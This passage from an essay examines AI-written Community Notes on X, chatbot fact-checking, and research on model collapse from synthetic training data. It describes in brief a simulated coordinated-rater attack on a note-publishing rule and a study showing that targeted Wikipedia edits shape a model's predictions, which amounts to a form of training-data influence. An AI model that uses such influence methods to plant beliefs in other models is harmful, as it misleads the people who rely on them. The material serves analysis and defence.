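Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to human work. By September 2026, X was publishing 86% more notes a day than before it admitted AI writers. If the Community Writer still accounted for 52% of them, the number from other writers would have fallen by about 11%, so nearly all of the Community Writer's notes would have added to the total rather than replaced other notes. In June, no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a published note. People may have seen no need to add one, as Miller and colleagues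 suggest, or they may never have looked at the post.

### How raters compare AI and human notes

R Street found that X published 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Some of the gap comes from the choice of posts. People can write about any post, whereas AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned, and X cuts an AI writer's daily limit if it chooses badly.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own AI writer, which searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence, and filtered its own drafts. It wrote 1,614 notes. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

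X published 13% of these AI notes and 18% of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. The AI notes usually came later, because the AI writer had no access to a post until enough users had flagged it. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. As the table of required ratings shows, having so few ratings makes it much harder for even a good note to be published.

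Individual ratings avoid most of this problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and the gap was similar among left-leaning raters. Among right-leaning raters, it was only about 0.01. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes still averaged slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes. Raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for neutral language and good sources.

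This is solid evidence that people like AI notes at least as much as human ones. Neither study checked whether the notes were true, and people could like a note that is false. X trains one of its writing models on notes that people found helpful and uses another model to predict which drafts they will approve. This system could come to produce notes that sound more neutral and better sourced without being more accurate, especially if many raters don't open the links.

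### Too few ratings for too many notes

R Street's figures imply that only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human ones received a verdict, favourable or not. The rest stayed marked "needs more ratings". Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes with that status had fewer than the ten ratings needed in practice for publication.

Many queued notes would probably pass if more people rated them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 queued notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have passed if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those old enough to judge, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Human raters are therefore the main bottleneck, as moderators are on Wikipedia and arXiv.

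X tries to make better use of its raters. The Community Writer skips posts that seem unlikely to get a published note, and a separate model deletes the Writer's notes if early ratings are poor, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026, the Community Writer's notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of published notes. It needed about a quarter as many ratings per published note as all other writers did.

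X could also lower its threshold for publishing notes. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. In a replay of past data, this rule added 35,945 notes to X's 91,670. It would also have published the notes chosen by both systems earlier, by a median of 0.9 hours. Raters whom X had picked at random rated the extra notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X selected.

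However, the combined system is easier to manipulate. In simulated attacks, five established accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%. Requiring many ratings protects X from people who want to publish false notes as well as from honest mistakes, so a better formula can't fully replace those ratings.

X is also testing a format that asks raters to do more. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a process in which a model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it until the rating settles or two weeks have passed. This may produce better notes, but each one could take more of the raters' time.

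### How well chatbots check facts without raters

Most people who use AI to check a claim ask a chatbot, and no panel of raters sees the answer. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, produced one of the largest international studies of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

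The EBU (2025) reported at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. Sourcing was poor in 31%, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The assistants had improved since a smaller BBC study earlier that year.

Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and the EBU uses the results to argue for regulation. The 45% figure describes the models of 2025 better than today's, but the EBU was still quoting it in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

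Tests from 2026 are more encouraging. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that when NPR tested chatbots on foreign propaganda, they mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were reliable and that none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave old figures as current, and some described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

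A chatbot that gives last year's figure has usually failed to find the right evidence, while one that applies an English rule to Scotland has found real evidence but misjudged what it shows. A better model may fix the second fault but not the first, because it may still be unable to access the evidence. While building a note writer, DiResta found that many websites block bots.

Li and Bakker's results also suggest that the supply of evidence matters. Their AI writer did especially well on health and on conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, perhaps because there is often no published source to check a new fake against.

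A test can separate search errors from judgement errors by giving the model each claim twice, once to research on its own and once with the evidence an expert used. If it gets 80 of 100 claims right on its own and 92 with the expert's evidence, then about 12 of its 20 errors come from search and eight from judgement. In that case, better access to sources would help more than a more capable model.

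### Why a proof is cheap to check

Mathematics has a form of checking that costs almost nothing. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, and one person reading a line a minute would need nearly 150 years of full-time work to finish it. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed the result by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

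The communities could do this so quickly because the proof was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Every step must follow from earlier ones by a small set of fixed rules, and a short program called the kernel tests each step. If one step in 17 million doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof, however convincing the rest looks and whether a person or a model wrote it.

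People still have to confirm that the statement in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions are right, and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. But this is far less work than following the argument, and the work hardly grows as the proof gets longer. If a writer produces ten times as much text, checking it therefore takes more computing time, which is cheap, instead of ten times as many hours of human reading.

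Lean's kernel can check a proof using only the file, but a claim such as "the government has cut hospital spending" can't be settled this way because the evidence lies outside the text. A checker first has to decide which years to compare and whether to adjust for inflation. The people who compiled the figures may have made mistakes, and next year's figures may change the answer.

Software can still check parts of such a claim almost for free. It can redo the arithmetic, search a speech for a quotation or test whether a link opens, as X does with its applicants' trial notes. But a link that opens may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, which was the most common fault in the machine-written Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education reviewed. Deciding whether a source supports a sentence, and whether to believe the source, takes judgement.

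### When the writer and the checker make the same mistakes

A language model can supply that judgement cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the note. Suppose one model writes 100 notes, ten of which contain an error, and a second model checks them and misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one false note gets through. But if half of the errors come from a source that the checker also trusts, it misses all five of those and perhaps one in ten of the rest, so between five and six false notes get through. Testing the checker on other writers' errors would not reveal this problem, because it would still miss only one in ten of them.

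Two language models, even from different companies, have usually learned from much of the same web and may retrieve the same pages, so a model that checks another's claims may share its errors. AI reviewers of scientific papers agree with one another more than human reviewers do. Lean's kernel, which checks mathematical proofs, avoids shared errors of this kind because it doesn't learn from text.

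On X, a note could be written and checked by closely related AI models. Two versions of Grok draft the Community Writer's notes, and other Grok models help decide which drafts to submit. An AI note writer that searches the web might also find Grokipedia, which Grok writes. A rater who is unsure about a note can then ask Grok whether it is right. If raters on the left and right both ask the same chatbot, their agreement offers no protection against its errors.

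Evidence that the AI writer never used can solve this, but more checking by similar models won't. A fact-checker who calls the statistics office or finds the original video adds something that wasn't on the web before, and AI writers can then cite it in thousands of notes. If fact-checkers close for lack of money, the model that writes a note on the next false story and the model that checks it may have only the same few pages to search.

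## Whether degraded sources make later models worse

Two language models can share an error because both learned it from the same web page. As models write more of the web, later models may learn earlier models' mistakes and pass them on. In experiments, researchers have made each model worse than the last until the output was nonsense, but only under conditions that developers can easily avoid. Three narrower harms are more plausible: machine-written errors in the training text, a shortage of new human writing, and the loss of trustworthy examples for telling good text from bad.

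### Nine generations of a small model

The best-known experiment comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a very small language model, on a set of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens, they had the model generate the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, had it generate another, and continued for nine generations. They ran the series five times.

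The damage was measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The starting model scored 115 on the Wikipedia text, and training on the real articles brought this down to 34. When later generations were trained only on machine-written text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The degradation was minor when each new training set also included a random 10% of the original articles.

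Given a test passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled account of Perpendicular architecture, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the models produced more and more of the text that the first model would have been most likely to produce, along with some that it would almost never have produced.

Part of the narrowing probably came from how the text was generated. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unusual wording was likely to disappear within a single generation of models.

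### Why variety shrinks and rare facts go first

The simplest case needs no language model. Take *n* values from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The maximum-likelihood fit uses the average of those values, *m*, as its mean, and their average squared distance from *m* as its variance, *s*². This is slightly too small, because *m* lies closer to the sample than the true mean does:

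average of (*x* − μ)² = *s*² + (*m* − μ)²

The left side is σ² on average. The last term is σ²/*n* on average, because that is the variance of a mean of *n* values. The expected value of *s*² is therefore σ²(1 − 1/*n*).

Each time we draw *n* new values from the fitted distribution and fit again, the expected variance is multiplied by the same factor, so after *t* rounds it is σ²(1 − 1/*n*)^*t*. With 100 values per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original (0.99^100).

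Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, but the variance still goes to zero. Shumailov and colleagues use this corrected estimate in their theorem. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original. A few series with unusually high variance keep the average up, while the typical series falls to about 36% of its starting variance after 100 rounds.

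Variance shrinks much more slowly when there is more data. With a million values a round, 99.99% of it would remain after 100 rounds. Including some original data also limits the loss. If a tenth of the 100 values in each round come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting level.

Rare facts disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 passages drawn at random from what the previous model would write. If a fact appears in one passage in 100, the chance that the whole sample misses it is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. If it appears in one passage in 1,000, the chance is 37%. If the sample misses a fact, the new model can't learn it. Real models don't store facts as separate items, so these percentages don't apply to them, but they probably also lose rare facts first.

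### Adding text instead of replacing it

Most of the early collapse experiments threw away the old data after each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if each model's output is added to everything that came before. They proved a result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples whose answers come from the latest fitted model plus random noise of variance σ². After *k* rounds the errors on real data are

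replacing: *k* × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

adding: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²) × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many rounds there are. Round *i* supplies only 1/*i* of the data available at that point, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/*i* as much as it would if that round's data were used alone, and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error.

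The table shows this calculation for 10 inputs, 111 examples a round and a noise variance of 1. The last column applies the same formula to a model that has received the same number of examples, all real.

| Rounds | Replacing | Adding | All real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

Adding synthetic data to the existing data prevents the runaway error, but the model at round 10 is still worse than the first, and its error is 17 times what the same quantity of real data would have given. A later paper, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), also notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

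The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and equally spread, that every round reuses the same inputs and adds the same number of examples, that the noise never changes, and that each model trains on everything collected so far. It also assumes that no new human data arrives and that nobody filters anything, and these two assumptions make the result pessimistic.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Error rose with each generation when they replaced the original stories with newly generated ones, and stayed level or fell when they kept the originals and added the new ones. Replacing the originals with a growing quantity of generated stories still made the models worse, though more slowly, so the benefit of keeping the originals did not come from having more text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written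 the original stories, so even the baseline was synthetic. With pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when the researchers kept the original pictures, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### When a small synthetic share limits progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argued that mixing in real data doesn't solve the problem. They also studied linear regression, with a share *p* of the training examples coming from a synthetic source whose answers are systematically wrong by an amount *c*². When there are many examples, *N*, for each of the *d* inputs, the error is approximately

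σ²*d*/*N* + *p*²*c*²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If the synthetic share stays constant, the error eventually stops falling.

They wrote that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause this, and *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, quotes 0.1%. However, the formula squares the share, so the minimum error falls quickly as the share shrinks. If σ² and *c*² are both 1, the minimum is 0.0001 at a 1% share, and the developer would need 10,000 examples per input before ordinary error fell to the same size. At a 24% share, the minimum is 0.058, and ordinary error falls to that size with 17 examples per input. A small share therefore matters in principle, but perhaps only at a level of accuracy that no one would notice.

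Dohmatob and colleagues showed that error stops falling as the amount of data grows, which is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' finding that error stops rising over successive generations of models. People who call both outcomes "collapse" and people who call neither outcome that will misunderstand each other.

The result depends on the systematic error, *c*², staying the same, but the error is smaller in text that comes from a better model or that somebody has checked. In a test with GPT-2 models and children's stories, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed improvement. The researchers expected improvement to stop eventually but didn't observe that. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, found that models can also "un-learn" particular skills when synthetic text leaves out rarer material.

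Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including a sudden jump in error, any rise in error at all, and the disappearance of rare material. Two of the four researchers had worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so *Position* gives one side of the dispute, but the confusion it documents is real. The researchers point out, for example, that in the normal-distribution theorem by Shumailov and colleagues, the distance from the original distribution grows because the mean wanders, while the variance shrinks.

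Schaeffer and colleagues also calculated how long total collapse would take in a simple model where each generation copies a random sample of the last. Total collapse here means that only a single outcome is left. The time is proportional to the amount of data, so with the quantity of text now available, people could train trillions of models before reaching that point. But in the same simple model, a fact that appears once in the data has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that catastrophic failure won't happen but that rare material will be lost, though they can't say how much or how fast.

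*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (July 2026) fits that forecast. Researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized model from Meta, on synthetic data and broke down its results on school mathematics problems by skill. The model got better at skills it already had and worse at those where it was weak, and an average score would have hidden much of this.

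### How much of the web models have written

The danger depends on the share of synthetic text, and estimates of that share vary widely. One estimate, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, is that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Common Crawl's archive is used in many training datasets. Visokay and colleagues found that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. This acceleration is a reason for some concern, because some proofs that adding text avoids runaway error require that AI output grow no faster than linearly.

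| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Least-connected nine-tenths of domains | 27.5% |

Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors, Open Pangram, on 490,000 English pages. According to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*, 10% of pages in Pew's July 2026 sample showed significant signs of AI writing. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

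Most of that gap must come from method. Pew counted the pages its detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and counted light AI editing. They also used labelled texts and pages from before 2022 to adjust for false alarms and missed pages. The adjustment is sensible, but the result then depends on how well the labelled texts represent the web. One of their two detectors, Binoculars, caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual test, so they used it only for English. Between a tenth and a third of English pages probably contain machine-written or machine-edited text.

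Pew found a higher share, 35%, among pages published since ChatGPT's release. But only 10–15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 July pages. The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote most of the text in 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. That share has been roughly stable since early 2025, while the share among all pages keeps rising as new pages are added.

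None of these figures measures the share in training data, which companies rarely publish. The figures give a page of advertising copy for a dog-walking service the same weight as a long reference article, and developers discard much of what they crawl.

### What developers do before training

Training at leading laboratories differs greatly from the experiment in *Nature*. The laboratories still have the old text, add new text from both people and machines, and choose what to use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls keeping real human data in the training data the standard protection against collapse. It also cites evidence that a model becomes more fragile if its synthetic text comes from a few sources instead of many.

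Developers first filter their training data with a classifier, a small program that scores each page for quality, and they drop low-scoring pages or use them less often. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the worst-scoring 9% of a web dataset raised scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.5%, even though the models had less data to learn from. However, such filters screen for bad writing and can easily pass a well-written falsehood.

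Developers also remove duplicates. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, compared documents across all its sources and dropped near-copies, because repetition is known to harm language models. This works against websites that copy one another, but less well against a false claim that a model has reworded many times.

Text collected before late 2022 contains almost no LLM output. Shumailov and colleagues suggested that companies that had already collected it would have an advantage, but latecomers can get much of it from Common Crawl, which has published its archive since 2008. Older text, however, contains no information about later developments.

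Developers can license text from publishers, forums and archives. A licence gives them the right to use the text but doesn't show that a person wrote it or that anyone checked it. The main benefit for source quality is that publishers can spend the fees on editing and moderation.

Companies also make synthetic text on purpose. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a toolkit that NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has released for producing it. The important difference from the collapse experiments is that developers can check this text before training on it. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems correctly, and a test rejects 38 of the 40 wrong answers. The developer keeps 62 answers, 97% of them right. The next model then learns from better material than the first could produce unaided, because the test supplied information that the first model lacked. Such tests exist for programs and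 formal proofs, but not for most encyclopedia articles.

### What better models in 2026 rule out

Models kept improving through 2026, while the machine-written share of the web grew faster than ever. So the present amount of synthetic text, handled the way leading developers handle it, does not stop progress or make models useless. This improvement is also strong evidence against any theory in which a 1% share of synthetic text is disastrous in practice.

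The improvement in later models doesn't show that the synthetic text was harmless. Over the same period, developers used more computing power, better training methods and tools such as web search, and the gains from these could have outweighed any harm from the text. To know, we'd need to compare today's models with ones trained in the same way on cleaner text.

A model's overall score can also rise while it loses rare knowledge. On a test with 950 questions about common subjects and 50 about obscure ones, a new model could improve from 80% to 90% on the common questions and fall from 40% to 20% on the obscure ones. Its total would still rise from 78% to 86.5%. The tests that companies advertise mostly measure difficult reasoning, while collapse theory predicts that rare knowledge will be lost first.

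The evidence that polluted text can damage a model is strong for small models in artificial conditions and weak for the models people use. I expect real damage to appear first in small languages, because they have less human text to dilute the errors, though even the Greenlandic case lacks a direct measurement.

### How much models depend on Wikipedia

If developers relied heavily on Wikipedia, damage to it would matter more than its size suggests. People who argue that they do often cite a figure of 48%, which measures ChatGPT's citations rather than developers' reliance on Wikipedia. Beutler Ink's newsletter *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might* reports that Wikipedia has 48% of ChatGPT's "top-10 citation share" and about 8% of citations in a dataset of 680 million. It took the numbers from *ChatGPT's New Gatekeepers* (2026), a press release from the communications firm 5W that presents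 a synthesis of tracking data. Profound, a company that sells such tracking, published the same numbers a year earlier in *AI platform citation patterns* (2025).

In Profound's data, Wikipedia received 7.8% of ChatGPT's citations between August 2024 and June 2025. That was 48% of the citations that went to the ten most-cited sites, which together received 16.3% of the total. Wikipedia's share was 0.6% in Google's AI Overviews, and it wasn't among Perplexity's top ten. 5W's own later test, *Citation Source Audit 2.0* (2026), found no clear leader in 275 answers from four chatbots. Wikipedia was one of six sites too close to separate.

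More importantly, these are all counts of links that chatbots show while answering. A model can learn a lot from Wikipedia in training and never cite it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide* comes closer to measuring that. It uses 27 sets of questions to compare a model trained on the Pile, a public dataset, with others that were each trained on the Pile with one type of source removed.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Change in average score | Change on Wikipedia-based questions |
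|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −3.5 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −3.2 |

For each percentage point of the data removed, removing Wikipedia lowered the average score about as much as removing Common Crawl (0.14 points against 0.18). On questions drawn from Wikipedia, it lowered scores about five times as much as removing Common Crawl did. An average loss of 0.3 points is small enough to be noise, because scores for individual groups varied much more. Removing Wikipedia appeared to raise one group of scores by 7.2 points and lower another by 5.3, and removing social media text, only 1% of the data, moved some groups up or down by more than 3 points.

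The experiment also understates what Wikipedia contributes. The rest of the web is full of copies and paraphrases of its articles, so removing them doesn't remove all the information in them. The researchers trained every model on a set of questions before testing it, which may have reduced some differences between the models. The models were also small and dated from 2023. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that models would fail without Wikipedia.

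Individual articles can measurably affect a model's predictions about their subjects. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group that adds sourced material on animal welfare. They trained a small Llama model on the text of 118 edits mixed with 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages, then estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. For questions on animal welfare, the ten most influential passages all came from the group's edits in each of five runs. For other questions about the same companies and people, the edits did no better than chance. The most influential edits gave specific commitments and dates.

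They conclude that a small campaign "measurably shapes" how models handle its subject, but their experiment shows less than that. Half of the training text came from the campaign, while 125 edits would be a tiny fraction of a real training set. The comparison passages were about other subjects, so any text about animal welfare might have had the same effect. The test measured how well the model predicted text, not what a chatbot would tell a user. One of the three also belongs to the group. The experiment is still good evidence that a model picks up the content of specific Wikipedia passages, which would apply to false passages as much as to true ones.

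### When people stop writing the new text

A training set can get worse even without any machine-written text if people stop writing down what they find out. This loss of source material is much better documented here than contamination by machine-written text. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow, for example, has fallen by about 99%.

How much this harms models is less certain. The best evidence concerns the age of the training text. *A Pretrainer's Guide* trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, and tested them on news, tweets and scientific papers from different years. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each year of mismatch between the training text and the test lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points, even after further training on text from the test's year. For a model with 20 million parameters, the drop was close to zero. If stale text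 harms larger models more, the problem may have grown since 2023, though two model sizes are hardly enough to establish a trend.

Developers can now substitute for public text in ways the old experiments did not. Models can look things up and run code, and Shumailov and colleagues predicted that records of real people using these systems would become more valuable. Since each company keeps its own records, a shortage of public text could hurt open models and newcomers more than the largest firms.

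The loss of public writing is certain, and it could plausibly make later models worse, though that effect has not been measured. The harm would be greatest for facts that somebody has to go out and collect, such as what a council decided last week.

### Losing the examples of good text

Developers need a standard of quality to build a filter, and they have often used Wikipedia. *AboutMe* (2024) lists several cases. OpenAI trained the classifier for GPT-3 on Wikipedia, books and pages linked to by Reddit users. Meta trained the one for its first LLaMA model to recognise pages that resemble Wikipedia's references. CCNet, a widely used set of tools for cleaning Common Crawl, ranks pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia can predict them.

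All of these methods could favour machine-written text. LLMs imitate an encyclopedia's neutral style very well, and their text is unusually predictable, which is how the Binoculars detector recognises it. A filter that keeps predictable pages may therefore keep a model's work and throw out a knowledgeable person's clumsy notes. The table uses invented filters to show how much this could matter for a crawl in which 24% of pages are machine-written.

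| Filter | Human pages kept | Machine pages kept | Machine share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises machine text fairly well | 80% | 20% | 7% |
| Prefers smooth, neutral prose | 50% | 80% | 34% |

Machine text in Wikipedia and its references could make such a filter worse, because the classifier would learn to treat that text as good writing. Developers can avoid this by training the classifier on an old copy of Wikipedia. That would preserve the standard of style, but an article from 2021 wouldn't help check a claim about 2026.

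Degraded sources can also distort the tests developers use to judge their models. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* used simulations to show that if LLMs have influenced the Wikipedia text in a translation test, models' scores may be too high and their ranking may change. Developers would then have trouble noticing damage from degraded training text.

There is less direct evidence for this harm than for any of the others. It consists of a simulation, the known design of some older filters, and an inference about how those filters would handle today's text. Current laboratories may well use better ones. I would still worry about this harm more than about pollution, because laboratories depend on filtering to keep pollution manageable.

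### An experiment that could separate the harms

The usual way to test a decision about training data is to train two otherwise identical models and change only the data. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training dataset of three trillion tokens, did this with models of 1.2 billion parameters, stopping each after 150 billion tokens to save money. The same method could compare the three harms by switching each one on and off:

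- For pollution, replace a quarter of the web text with unchecked machine-written text on the same subjects.
- For missing text, remove all human writing after a certain date on some chosen subjects, and fill the space with older human text.
- For the lost standard, filter the web text with a classifier trained on a Wikipedia where a tenth of the articles are unchecked machine output, instead of one from before ChatGPT.

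That makes eight combinations. Running each three times, to separate real effects from chance, requires training 24 models on a total of 3.6 trillion tokens, about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.

Ordinary test questions would miss rare facts, so the researchers should plant some in the original human text. They could invent people, beetles and software functions, and describe each in one, 10, 100 or 1,000 passages. A model trained on that text would write the machine-written replacement, and the researchers could then check which facts survived. If the facts that appeared once or ten times vanished while the common ones stayed, the result would support collapse theory in a test closer to real practice than the one with nine generations of OPT-125m. To measure the effect of missing text, the researchers should ask about events after the cut-off date, with and without web search.

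The researchers should repeat at least part of the experiment with a larger model, since Dohmatob and colleagues found that size can increase or reduce the damage. The most useful result would show how the harms combine. If pollution did little damage with the clean classifier and a lot with the contaminated one, a small set of carefully checked text would give developers more protection than removing every machine-written page.
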